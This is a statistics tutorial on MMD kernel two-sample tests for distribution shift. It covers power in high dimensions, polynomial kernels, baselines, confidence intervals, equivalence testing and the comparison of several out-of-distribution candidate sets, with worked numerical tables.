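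The values are total distances, so a shift of 0.68 could mean that one coordinate moved by 0.68 standard deviations or that all 1,024 moved by 0.02 each. The test is equally likely to detect either. An analyst who knew in advance which coordinate might move could run an ordinary t-test on it and detect a shift of 0.18 with the same 500 points per sample. The MMD test needs a shift of 0.68 because it tests all 1,024 coordinates at once.

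Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so the table overstates the test's power on them. For a common covariance matrix Σ, the null standard deviation is √8 ‖Σ‖/n, and every nonzero correlation increases ‖Σ‖. If all pairs of 1,024 standardised coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, the squared entries of Σ would add up to about 11,500 instead of 1,024. With 500 points per sample, the null standard deviation would be 0.61 instead of 0.18.

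A pilot study can estimate the standard deviation of the MMD estimate under no shift without assuming a covariance matrix. The analyst repeatedly draws two separate samples of n points each from the in-distribution data, computes the MMD estimate each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results. For any polynomial kernel, if the data have enough finite moments, this standard deviation scales with 1/n, so increasing each sample from 500 to 2,000 points divides it by about four.

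All such power calculations assume a particular kind of difference between the distributions. Gretton and colleagues proved that no sample size guarantees high power against every difference. With a polynomial kernel, the test also cannot detect differences that appear only in moments of higher order than the kernel's degree, however large the sample.

### Power in high dimensions

Kernel tests can lose power as dimension grows. For a bounded kernel, the guaranteed limit on the error in estimating MMD does not depend on dimension. But squared MMD can shrink as dimension grows, and an estimate with the same error then no longer separates it from zero. Many researchers once believed that dimension had little effect on kernel tests. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced this belief partly to confusing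 the estimation of MMD with testing whether it is zero.

Reddi and colleagues also found that simulations could show any trend in power, depending on how the difference between P and Q changed with dimension. Suppose P is a normal distribution centred on the origin with identity covariance, and Q is the same distribution centred on either (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). Some earlier simulations used the second option, in which every new coordinate adds to the difference, and power hardly fell. Reddi and colleagues argued that a fair comparison should hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which only the first option does. This divergence measures how much information each observation gives for telling Q from P.

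With a linear kernel, squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means, so the effect of dimension on power depends on how the shift scales with the number of coordinates, d. If the distance between the means is fixed at 1, squared MMD stays at 1 while the null standard deviation of its estimate grows like √d. With 100 points per sample, power then falls to about one half at around 450 coordinates. If the mean of each coordinate shifts by 1 instead, squared MMD equals d, which grows faster than √d, so power rises with dimension.

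Reddi and colleagues ran the fair version with a Gaussian kernel at a range of bandwidths. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth, and the median heuristic gave the highest power. With Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, power also fell with dimension at every bandwidth, but bandwidths well above the median gave higher power than the median heuristic.

*Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) also finds that wide kernels work well for detecting shifts in location. The test's power to detect a pure location shift rose to 96.6% when the kernel was widened until it compared little more than squared distances.

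The null standard deviation of the degree-j term generally grows like d^(j/2), so increasing the dimension adds more noise to higher-degree terms. For d independent standard normal coordinates, it is about √(8d)/n for the mean term D₁ and 4d/n for the second-moment term D₂. With 1,024 coordinates and 500 points per sample, these are 0.18 and 8.2. If the variance of every coordinate rises by 5%, D₂ is 1,024 × 0.05² = 2.56, and the kernel (x·y)² needs about 4,000 points per sample to detect the change with 80% power.

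The KID kernel, (x·y/d + 1)³, needs far more data to detect the same change, about 90,000 points per sample for 80% power. Its weights make the random variation in the mean term much larger than the contribution of D₂. This helps explain why Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the KID kernel missed most rotations, which changed only how the coordinates varied together. Testing the second-moment term separately avoids the problem, but testing several terms requires a correction for multiple tests.

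### When many coordinates do little harm

The variation depends on ‖C_P + C_Q‖ and not directly on the number of coordinates, so a test on very long vectors can still be powerful. For example, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether commercial services run the language model they advertise by comparing their texts with texts from the published model. Its Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, the unit of text that language models process.

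The Hamming kernel is a polynomial kernel of degree one. If each token is represented by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, the inner product of two such vectors is 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Adding these products over positions gives the Hamming kernel. Squared MMD with this kernel therefore compares how often each token occurs at each position, but not how tokens at different positions depend on each other.

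A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 coordinates per position, but most tokens are rare, so their coordinates hardly vary. For one position, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix is at most the probability that two random draws give the same token, so it cannot exceed 1. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% against a range of model alterations, using an average of only 10 samples per prompt. They tested 31 services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published models.

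### Samples of unequal size

In-distribution data are often plentiful while candidate data are scarce. Earlier methods for choosing a kernel assumed samples of equal size, so using them could mean discarding data. Wei and colleagues showed that when the sizes are unequal, the smaller sample determines how fast the estimate converges.

Their exact variance formula for unequal sizes appears to contain an error, as Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, report. The corrected version for samples of m and n points is

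(4/m) ΔᵀC_PΔ + (4/n) ΔᵀC_QΔ + 2‖C_P‖²/(m(m−1)) + 2‖C_Q‖²/(n(n−1)) + 4⟨C_P, C_Q⟩/(mn),

where the last bracket is the sum of the products of matching entries.

With a linear kernel, adding the same vector to every data point leaves the unbiased estimate unchanged, so its variance cannot depend on where the origin is. The formula of Wei and colleagues contains a term that depends on the origin, which confirms that it needed correcting. The corrected formula has no such term. The error does not affect their results for large samples, where the extra term becomes negligible.

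For the linear kernel with uncorrelated coordinates, the null standard deviation is approximately √(2d) (1/m + 1/n). With 1,024 coordinates and 500 candidate points, it falls as the in-distribution sample grows:

| In-distribution points | Null standard deviation | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.113 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.49 |
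| No limit | 0.091 | 0.48 |

Unlimited in-distribution data can therefore at most halve the standard deviation, and most of that reduction comes from the first few thousand points. Reducing it much further requires more candidate data.

Wei and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 images in their comparison with CIFAR-10.1. Power was 0.71 with equal sample sizes, 0.96 with twice as many CIFAR-10 images and 1 with four times as many. Part of this gain may come from a better kernel, because they also used proportionally more CIFAR-10 images to learn it.

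Analysts also need to estimate the variance from data, but inserting sample averages into the formula gives a biased estimate. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (2019) covers samples of equal size, and Zhong and colleagues now provide an unbiased estimator for unequal ones. It estimates each component of the formula separately, so analysts could use the component estimates from a pilot study to predict the standard deviation at other values of m and n. Their fast algorithm works only for the Laplace kernel. With a polynomial kernel, computing time grows with the square of the sample size, as it does for MMD itself.

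### Shifts that affect only part of a dataset

If only a fraction f of a candidate set comes from a different distribution R and the rest comes from P, the set's mean embedding is (1 − f)μ(P) + fμ(R), which differs from μ(P) by f(μ(R) − μ(P)). Squared MMD is therefore f² times what it would be if every item came from R. The smallest detectable squared MMD shrinks like 1/n, so the required sample size n grows like 1/f². Detecting a shift in 10% of the items takes about 100 times as many points as detecting the same shift in all of them.

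Experiments on images show how steep this is. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in test sets from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran several tests for shift at sample sizes from 10 to 10,000. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments for three of the tests. Its detection rates differed from the original ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, depending on the test, and by only 0.007 for MMD at 1,000 images.

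The reproduction used MMD with a Gaussian kernel on at most 1,000 images. When every image had added noise, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only at 1,000 images. When 10% of the images had noise, it stayed near 0.4, which is consistent with detection needing around 100,000 images. Rotating, shifting or enlarging the images was easier to detect, with 200 images being enough when all were altered and 500 when half were. When 10% were altered, no test detected these changes at any sample size.

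The type of shift mattered as much as the fraction of images affected. At 1,000 images, MMD detected the removal of a class in 60% of comparisons on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, but it detected adversarial changes, small alterations designed to fool a classifier, in only 7% of comparisons on CIFAR-10. With as few as 50 images, MMD could detect shifts that both altered images and changed the mix of classes, even when only 10% of the images were altered, probably because the change in classes affected the whole set.

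Pullu and colleagues also tested data from Trendyol, an online retailer, after changing an artificial label in some rows. They compared blocks of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows, using an approximation to MMD with a Gaussian kernel. When the changes affected 5–10% of labels, the test detected 80.4% of the altered blocks and flagged 3.2% of the unaltered ones. When the changes affected 0.3–0.6% of labels, the test could not reliably tell altered from unaltered blocks. These changes were 18 times smaller, which makes squared MMD about 320 times smaller.

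### Polynomial kernels in particle physics

The most detailed experiments on the power of polynomial kernels come from particle physics, where researchers check whether fast simulators reproduce the output of slower, more accurate ones. *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (Kansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Kernel Physics Distance, an MMD with a polynomial kernel on physical measurements, and compared it with a Fréchet distance computed like FID but corrected for bias by extrapolating to an infinite sample.

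The first tests used two-dimensional normal data with seven known distortions. Two of the distortions replaced the normal distribution with a mixture of two normal distributions, keeping the overall means, variances and covariances the same. The cubic kernel was not sensitive to the mixtures, but a quartic kernel gave values 2.3 and 16 null standard errors above the value for undistorted data. The Fréchet distance could not detect the mixtures because it depends only on the means and covariances.

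For the other distortions, the Fréchet distance was generally more sensitive. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in one coordinate gave 134 null standard errors with the Fréchet distance and 3 with the quartic kernel. The size of this gap is uncertain because Kansal and colleagues used the largest sample they had tested for each measure, and these samples may have differed in size. They reported the median of ten MMD measurements instead of the mean because the values were so sensitive to outlying samples.

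On simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, the Fréchet distance was again the most sensitive to every distortion. In a comparison of two simulators, MPGAN and GAPT, the Kernel Physics Distance multiplied by 1,000 was −0.001 ± 0.004 for MPGAN, 0.001 ± 0.005 for GAPT and −0.006 ± 0.005 for separate samples of the reference data, so it did not clearly distinguish any of the three. The Fréchet distance separated all three, at 0.30 ± 0.06 for MPGAN, 0.66 ± 0.09 for GAPT and 0.08 ± 0.03 for the reference samples.

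In 2024, *Refereeing the Referees* compared tests at equal sample sizes. It applied distortions of adjustable strength ε and searched for the ε at which the average test statistic just reached the 5% threshold, where power is roughly one half. The table gives these values for correlated normal data with 20 coordinates and 50,000 points per sample. A smaller ε means a more sensitive test. The mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averages the one-dimensional test over all coordinates.

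| Distortion | MMD, quartic kernel | Fréchet distance | Mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving each mean by up to ε | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Shuffling a fraction ε of each coordinate | 0.031 | 0.005 | Not sensitive |
| Raising values to the power 1 + ε | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0060 |
| Adding noise with standard deviation ε | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Shuffling weakens the correlations without changing any single coordinate's distribution. The Fréchet distance detected shuffling at about a sixth of the strength at which MMD did. MMD was slightly better than the others at detecting that values had been raised to a different power, and much worse at detecting added noise. The data may explain part of this pattern, because the means lay between −5 and 5 while each coordinate had a variance of 1. On uncentred data, a polynomial kernel responds mainly to differences in means, which change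 when values are raised to a power but not when noise is added.

A likelihood-ratio test that used both exact distributions detected the mean shift at a strength of 0.006, a tenth of what MMD needed. This is the most powerful test possible, but it can't be used when the distributions are unknown. Computing the null distribution took almost four hours for MMD and about two minutes for the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

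Preprocessing strongly affected the same comparison on real jet measurements, again with 50,000 points per sample. In the original units, MMD detected the loss of correlation only after 80% of each coordinate had been shuffled. After the three measurements were standardised, MMD detected it at 8%, and the threshold for the Fréchet distance fell from 22% to 0.6%. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* has since adopted this evaluation method for simulated particle showers.

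## How to read a single MMD value

Standardising the jet measurements let MMD detect the lost correlation at 8% shuffling instead of 80%. Preprocessing can change the MMD value even more. A squared MMD of 0.5 could therefore come from a serious shift, a trivial one or no shift at all.

### The same shift in different units

With γ = c = 1, the squared MMD of a cubic kernel is 3D₁ + 3D₂ + D₃. Suppose the in-distribution data follow the standard normal distribution and the candidate data follow the same distribution shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation. Now multiply every number in both datasets by 2, which multiplies each D_j by 4^j:

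| Term | Original data | Doubled data | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D₁ | 0.120 | 0.480 | 4 |
| 3D₂ | 0.005 | 0.077 | 16 |
| D₃ | 0.370 | 23.7 | 64 |
| Squared MMD | 0.49 | 24.2 | 49 |

The means still differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and a t-test would give the same result as before. But squared MMD is 49 times as large, and the third-moment term now makes up 98% of it instead of 75%.

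The factor that converts the old values into the new ones depends on which moments differ. If the candidate data instead have the same mean and a variance of 1.5, squared MMD is 0.75 before the doubling and 12 after it. The change in variance therefore gives a larger value than the shift in the mean in the original units, but a smaller one in the doubled units. Dividing γ by 4 exactly reverses the doubling.

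Squared MMD with a polynomial kernel also has no general maximum against which to compare a value. With a Gaussian kernel, it cannot exceed 2. With the cubic kernel above and unit-length vectors, the maximum is 16, reached only when every item in one dataset has the same vector and every item in the other has the opposite vector.

### Settings to hold fixed

The next table starts from the same shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a squared MMD of 0.49, and changes one setting at a time.

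| Change | New value |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing: add 10 to every data point | 3,869 |
| Degree: 2 instead of 3 | 0.08 |
| Offset: 10 instead of 1 | 12.4 |
| Scale: γ = 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.11 |
| Form: MMD instead of squared MMD | 0.70 |

Two values are comparable only if all these settings match. The representation must match too, including the network, the layer and any prompt given with the text. Different encoders produce different coordinates, and no formula converts one encoder's MMD into another's. If the estimates are biased, the sample sizes must also match.

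In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fixed these settings to compare candidate training sets for language models. They encoded 5,000 random items from each set with the same embedding model and used a Gaussian kernel of width 1 throughout. For each subject, they measured the MMD between every candidate and a reference set, such as a collection of mathematics training examples. They report the square root of the biased estimate, so two samples from the same distribution would score at most about √(2/5,000) = 0.02 on average.

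In mathematics, candidates closer to the reference set tended to produce better models, with an average correlation of 0.86 across three base models. The relationship was much weaker in finance and law. MMD values computed with the same settings can be compared with one another, but how much a given distance matters depends on the task.

### The within-distribution baseline

A within-distribution baseline shows what values to expect when there is no shift. If the real comparison has m in-distribution points and n candidate points, the procedure is:

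1. Draw m points at random from the in-distribution data, and n others from the rest.
2. Compute the unbiased estimate between the two samples, with the same settings as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat with new random splits, a few hundred times if possible.
4. Record the mean, standard deviation and upper percentiles of the estimates.

The two samples must be disjoint because shared items lower the estimate. Their sizes must match those in the real comparison because the spread of the null distribution depends on them. If there is too little in-distribution data, an analyst can use smaller samples and rescale the standard deviation, which is proportional to 1/m + 1/n. Prompts from the same conversation should stay on the same side of each split.

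Unbiased estimates from random splits average about zero. A mean well above zero suggests that the program uses the biased estimate or clips negative values.

Random splits of the in-distribution data measure only sampling error. Splitting by week, site or source also shows how much the data vary naturally. Suppose the MMD values between random splits have a standard deviation of 0.001, the value between January and February is 0.004, and the value for a candidate set is 0.005. The candidate's value is five standard deviations above zero, but the candidate is only slightly further from the in-distribution data than January is from February.

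*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) reports baselines of this kind for a benchmark of vector search, in which a program looks for the stored vectors closest to a query. For each dataset, the paper compares samples of the stored collection with each other, then compares the collection with the queries. Its MMD combines kernels of several widths. The table shows six of the paper's eight datasets, with the Fréchet distance for the same comparisons.

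| Collection | MMD, within | MMD, to queries | Fréchet, within | Fréchet, to queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex images | 0.0010 | 0.085 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| HotpotQA passages | 0.0022 | 0.208 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| LAION images | 0.0009 | 0.330 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet images | 0.0013 | 0.427 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Forum posts encoded with MUVERA | 0.0011 | 0.234 | 6.13 | 47.3 |
| Attention keys from Llama-3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.802 | 0.19 | 32.7 |

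The Fréchet distances show why a baseline is necessary. Two samples of the same forum posts are 6.13 apart, which is 12 times the distance between the Yandex images and their text search queries. The two distances are not on the same scale, because the forum posts' MUVERA vectors have 5,120 coordinates and the Yandex vectors have 200. A polynomial kernel on unnormalised vectors has the same problem.

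### Dividing by the baseline

The ratio of an MMD value to its baseline depends heavily on random error in the baseline, which is very small. This makes the ratio a poor basis for reporting that a candidate set is "300 times further away" than in-distribution data. For example, the ImageNet queries have a larger MMD than the LAION queries but a smaller ratio (328 versus 366), only because the ImageNet baseline is 0.0013 and the LAION baseline is 0.0009.

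With the unbiased estimate, the ratio of a candidate set's score to the baseline can be meaningless, because the baseline is zero on average and often negative. If a candidate set scores 0.02 and three random splits give baselines of 0.0001, −0.0002 and 0.0004, the ratios are 200, −100 and 50.

Dividing by the baseline's standard deviation avoids the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, a paper from September 2026, compute

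z = (value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation,

taking the baseline from disjoint subsets of human-written text that match the evaluation samples in size. Subtracting the mean also corrects for bias, which matters here because they use the biased estimate. Their measure, CHORD, applies a Gaussian kernel to the internal activations of a language model that has been prompted to consider a passage's coherence.

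In one experiment, 500 human-written passages were damaged in nine ways and, separately, paraphrased. With the main encoder, passages with reversed causes and effects scored 25.6, passages with contradictions scored 84.3 and passages with shuffled words scored 740. The paraphrases scored 6.0, which is far outside the range of sampling error, so a test would report a significant difference between them and the human text even though their meaning was the same.

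Liu and colleagues therefore counted a kind of damage as detected only if it scored reliably higher than paraphrasing. They resampled the passages 200 times and required the 95% confidence interval for the difference in z to lie above zero. All nine kinds of damage met this requirement with CHORD. MAUVE with features from GPT-2, an older language model, scored 27.6 for contradictions and 27.3 for paraphrases, so its high score for contradictions did not show that it had detected them.

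Standardised scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes. The standard deviation of the baseline shrinks like 1/n, so z grows in proportion to n for a fixed difference. In the example with the cubic kernel and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the average z is about 1 with 100 points per sample and about 97 with 10,000.

Normal tables do not apply to z either. In this example, the null distribution has a long right tail, so its values fall more than three standard deviations above the mean about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a normal distribution.

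### Significance and size

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if P = Q, and it depends on the sample size as well as the shift. For example, with a linear kernel on single numbers with variance 1, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations gives a squared MMD of 0.0001, which is too small to matter in almost any application. But with a million points per sample, the estimated shift is typically about seven standard errors from zero, and the test almost always rejects P = Q. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a squared MMD 2,500 times as large, but with ten points per sample the test misses it about 80% of the time.

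The estimate of squared MMD is the better guide to the size of a shift, provided that the analyst can relate it to a familiar difference. To do this, the analyst can alter the in-distribution data by a known amount and compute MMD with the same settings. For instance, replacing a fraction f of the items with items from another source R gives f² times the squared MMD of R. If R has a squared MMD of 2.0 and a candidate set has 0.02, the candidate is as far from the in-distribution data as a mixture containing 10% of R, since 0.1² × 2.0 = 0.02. The candidate need not contain anything from R, because the mixture only serves as an example of a difference with the same MMD that people can inspect.

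### A confidence interval for the difference

An estimate of size also needs a margin of error. When P and Q differ, the unbiased estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so an approximate 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 ŝ,

where ŝ is the estimated standard deviation of the estimate. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, calculate ŝ with a jackknife, a method based on leaving out one point at a time. Nearly the same result comes from the witness function. For each in-distribution point, take its average kernel value with the other in-distribution points and subtract its average kernel value with the candidate points. For each candidate point, take its average kernel value with the in-distribution points and subtract its average with the other candidate points. Call the variances of these two sets of differences V₁ and V₂. Then

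ŝ² = 4V₁/m + 4V₂/n.

If the items come in conversations, the jackknife should leave out whole conversations instead of single items.

For the cubic kernel and the shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, an estimate equal to the true value of 0.49 gives these intervals:

| Points per sample | 95% interval for squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 500 | −0.26 to 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 to 0.66 |

With 500 points per sample, the data are compatible with no difference and with one more than twice the true size.

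The interval is unreliable when the true MMD is close to zero, because the estimate is then not approximately normal. Liu and Gandy also note that the jackknife can underestimate the true variance. An analyst should therefore use a permutation test to decide whether the distributions differ, and use the interval to describe the size of a clear difference.

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, also needs care because repeated items bring back the bias. The resampled estimates average to the biased estimate, so an interval taken directly from their percentiles is too high.

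### Testing whether a difference exceeds a tolerance

Sometimes the question is whether a shift is larger than one already known to be acceptable. A closeness test has the null hypothesis that the distance between P and Q is at most a tolerance ε, and it rejects this hypothesis if the data show a larger distance. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, ICML 2026) develops such a test for kernel methods.

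Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using the normal approximation at a distance of exactly ε. At level 0.05, the threshold is ε plus 1.645 estimated standard deviations. A permutation test can't be used to set it because P and Q may differ under this null hypothesis, so their points are not exchangeable. Shuffling them would simulate a distance of zero instead of ε.

They suggest setting the tolerance ε to the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be harmless. For example, a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also performs well on Pascal VOC, another collection, so the distance between those two could serve as ε. If no such pair exists, they suggest adding noise to one dataset and using the largest amount that still seems negligible for the application.

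Some pairs of distributions are easier to tell apart than others with the same MMD. In one experiment, every pair of 30-dimensional distributions had a squared MMD of 0.005 under a Gaussian kernel. When the pairs were tested with samples of 50, the p-values fell as the lengths of the mean embeddings, ‖μ(P)‖ and ‖μ(Q)‖, increased.

The reason lies in the variance. If k(x, x) equals a constant K for every point, the total variance of the features under P is K − ‖μ(P)‖². A longer mean embedding therefore means that the points are more tightly concentrated in feature space, so the estimate of MMD contains less noise. Zhou and colleagues rescale squared MMD to take this into account:

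NAMMD = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖² / (4K − ‖μ(P)‖² − ‖μ(Q)‖²).

NAMMD stands for norm-adaptive MMD and always lies between 0 and 1. With K = 1 and a squared MMD of 0.1, NAMMD is 0.028 if both squared norms are 0.2 and 0.042 if both are 0.8. Since its denominator is always between 2K and 4K, two pairs of datasets with the same squared MMD differ in NAMMD by at most a factor of two.

The gains over ordinary MMD were consistent but mostly small. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues built pairs of distributions from five datasets so that the NAMMD of the tested pair exceeded the tolerance by 0.01, then applied both closeness tests with the same kernel. Average power was:

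| Tolerance | MMD | NAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 0.928 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.951 |
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.984 |

The advantage was larger in a two-dimensional example where the tested pair was much more concentrated than the reference pair. Rescaling raised power from 0.33 to 0.52 with the median-heuristic kernel. But a kernel 0.3 times as wide raised the power of ordinary MMD to 0.90, so the choice of kernel mattered more than the rescaling. The theorem behind the method requires the tested pair to have longer mean embeddings than the reference pair, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the theorem does not show NAMMD to be better in general.

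They also compared ImageNet with four variants of it, using samples of 150 images and features from an image classifier. They set the tolerance to one variant's distance from ImageNet and tested whether another variant was further away. The results matched the order of the variants by how much accuracy the classifier lost on them, although the test used no labels. In separate checks with 500 to 2,000 images, where the tested variant was no further away than the tolerance, the NAMMD test wrongly rejected 2.7% to 5.2% of the time.

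The method covers only bounded, shift-invariant kernels, which depend on x − y alone, so k(x, x) is the same for every x. This includes the Gaussian kernel but not polynomial kernels. Polynomial kernels still have the original problem, as Zhou and colleagues show with the kernel (x·y + c)^p and distributions on the two points √c and −√c. The two distributions give √c probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 in one pair, and 3/4 and 1 in another. Both pairs have a squared MMD of (2c)^p/8, but the lengths of the mean embeddings differ between the pairs.

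The remedy fails because a longer mean embedding no longer implies less variance. For the cubic kernel with γ = c = 1, multiplying standard normal data by 2 raises ‖μ(P)‖² from 4 to 49 and the total variance of the features from 24 to 1,068. Unit-length embeddings avoid this problem because k(x, x) is the same for every item, but Zhou and colleagues' guarantees do not cover them.

For a polynomial kernel, an analyst can instead test squared MMD against a tolerance ε. The analyst can conclude at level 0.05 that squared MMD exceeds ε if the estimate minus 1.645 ŝ is greater than ε, where ŝ is the estimated standard error. The tolerance must be well above zero for the normal approximation to be adequate.

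### Testing for equivalence

Zhou and colleagues interpret a failure to reject as "within tolerance". Liu and Gandy object that a test with too little data also fails to reject, so with a sample of ten, almost any two datasets would appear close enough. They instead use an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that MMD is at least θ, the equivalence margin, and rejecting it is evidence that the distributions are closer than that. A Type I error now means declaring two datasets equivalent when they are not, and the analyst controls its rate in advance.

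Liu and Gandy's simpler test uses the normal approximation and declares equivalence at level 0.05 if the estimate of squared MMD plus 1.645 ŝ is below θ². Suppose the margin θ is the distance produced by a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, for which the cubic kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.79. In the earlier example with 10,000 points per sample, the interval from 0.33 to 0.66 lies below 0.79, so the test declares the datasets equivalent. A permutation test on the same data would almost certainly reject P = Q. Both results are correct, because the difference between the datasets is detectable but smaller than the margin. With 500 points per sample, the interval extends to 1.25 and the data do not establish equivalence.

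When the margin is small, the normal approximation is poor and the test declares equivalence too often. Liu and Gandy therefore propose a second test based on the triangle inequality, which implies that the true MMD is at most the observed, unsquared MMD plus the distances between each sample and its own distribution. They estimate these two sampling errors by giving the points random weights, and find a bound that the sum of the errors exceeds only 5% of the time. The test declares equivalence if the observed MMD plus this bound is less than θ.

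The bound makes the test conservative. With a linear kernel, one-dimensional data with variance 1, and 1,000 points per sample, the bound is about 0.10. The test therefore cannot establish equivalence within a margin smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation, even if the two sample means are identical.

Liu and Gandy compared the tests on images of handwritten digits. One distribution contained only ones, and the other contained ones mixed with a growing share of threes. The normal test declared equivalence too often when the distance was at or beyond the margin. The second test controlled its error rate and still detected equivalence when the share of threes was small. In their experiments with normal distributions, the second test had less power than the normal test.

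### Choosing the margin

The conclusion of an equivalence test depends on the margin θ, and no statistical rule can determine how much shift an application can tolerate. In clinical trials, regulations sometimes set the margin. For other cases, Liu and Gandy propose using the smallest margin that guarantees a chosen power when the distributions are the same. For 80% power, this margin is the sum of two bounds on the sampling error, one exceeded 5% of the time and the other 20% of the time. In the example with a linear kernel, it is 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 standard deviations.

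However, this margin depends on the amount of data. With 100 points per sample instead of 1,000, it grows to 0.54 standard deviations, so two datasets called "equivalent" could differ by an amount that would be serious in many applications. The calculation is useful for finding out what can be established from a sample. A margin is easier to interpret if it is based on a harmless reference pair or on the shift at which a model's accuracy begins to fall. The analyst should set the margin before looking at the candidate data.

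### What changes with a polynomial kernel

Liu and Gandy assume a characteristic kernel, so that a small MMD indicates that the whole distributions are similar. With a polynomial kernel, an equivalence test compares only moments up to the kernel's degree. Given enough data, a test with a cubic kernel would find the standard normal distribution equivalent to a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, however small the equivalence margin. The triangle inequality still holds, since MMD is still a distance between mean embeddings, but the cubic test supports only the conclusion that the moments up to degree three are close.

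The interval and the equivalence tests also assume that the squared kernel value for two independent points has a finite mean. Heavy-tailed activations may break this assumption, which would leave both without a theoretical basis.

The result that justifies the random weights in the second test also assumes that every kernel value lies between 0 and some constant. A polynomial kernel meets this condition on unit-length vectors if γ is no larger than c, but not on unbounded data. But normalising the vectors does not make the kernel characteristic.

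## Comparing several candidate out-of-distribution sets

A developer often has several candidate sets, usually of different sizes, and wants to know which is furthest from the in-distribution data and whether the model will perform worst on it. MMD can often rank the sets by distance, but whether distance predicts performance depends on how the datasets differ.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a company has trained a model to sort customers' questions by product, using questions from its web form. It has 4,000 held-out questions from the form as in-distribution data, and three candidate sets: the following year's questions from the same form, transcripts of phone calls, and posts from a user forum. An analyst turns each text into a unit-length embedding, uses a cubic kernel with γ = c = 1, and runs a permutation test with 9,999 shuffles for each candidate.

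| Candidate set | Items | Estimate of squared MMD | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's web form | 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| Phone transcripts | 100 | 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.008 to 0.032 | 0.06 |
| Forum posts | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.022 to 0.038 | 0.0001 |

Next year's questions and the forum posts both differ from the in-distribution data, and the forum posts differ more, since their whole interval lies above the interval for next year's questions. But if separate months of the in-distribution data also differ by about 0.004, the difference for next year's questions is no larger than the data's normal variation.

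The interval for the phone transcripts includes both 0 and 0.030, so they could have no shift or be as far away as the forum posts. The p-value of 0.06 therefore doesn't show that they are in-distribution, and the estimates don't show that they are three times as far away as next year's questions.

P-values are unsuitable for ranking the sets by shift because they also depend on sample size. Next year's questions have a lower p-value than the phone transcripts, even though their estimate is only a third as large, because there are 40 times as many of them. With only 100 of next year's questions, the same estimate of 0.004 would have a p-value above 0.2. Next year's questions and the forum posts both have a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest possible with 9,999 shuffles, although one estimate is more than seven times the other.

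The biased estimate would also rank the sets wrongly, because its error is largest for the smallest set. If the kernel averages about 2 over pairs of different items, the phone transcripts would score about 0.07 and the forum posts about 0.04.

*GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark that tests language models on out-of-distribution text, draws the same number of sentences from both datasets in each comparison and averages the estimates over repeated draws. Equal sizes are not essential with the unbiased estimate, so the analyst can use all the data and check the intervals to see which estimates are imprecise.

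### Testing which of two sets is closer

Two candidate sets can differ clearly in distance even when their intervals overlap, so a direct test of the difference is better than comparing intervals by eye. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed one. Let X be an in-distribution sample of m points, and let Y and Z be candidate samples of n and r points. The null hypothesis is that Y's distribution is at least as close to the in-distribution data as Z's. The test statistic is

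D = estimate(X, Y) − estimate(X, Z),

with the same kernel in both estimates. A large positive D is evidence that Z's distribution is closer.

The two estimates are correlated because they share X. If X happens to contain too many long questions, for example, every candidate set of long texts will seem closer than it is. Part of this shared error disappears in the subtraction, and the average similarity within X cancels exactly. In large samples, the variance that remains is approximately

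Var(D) = 4V_X/m + 4V_Y/n + 4V_Z/r.

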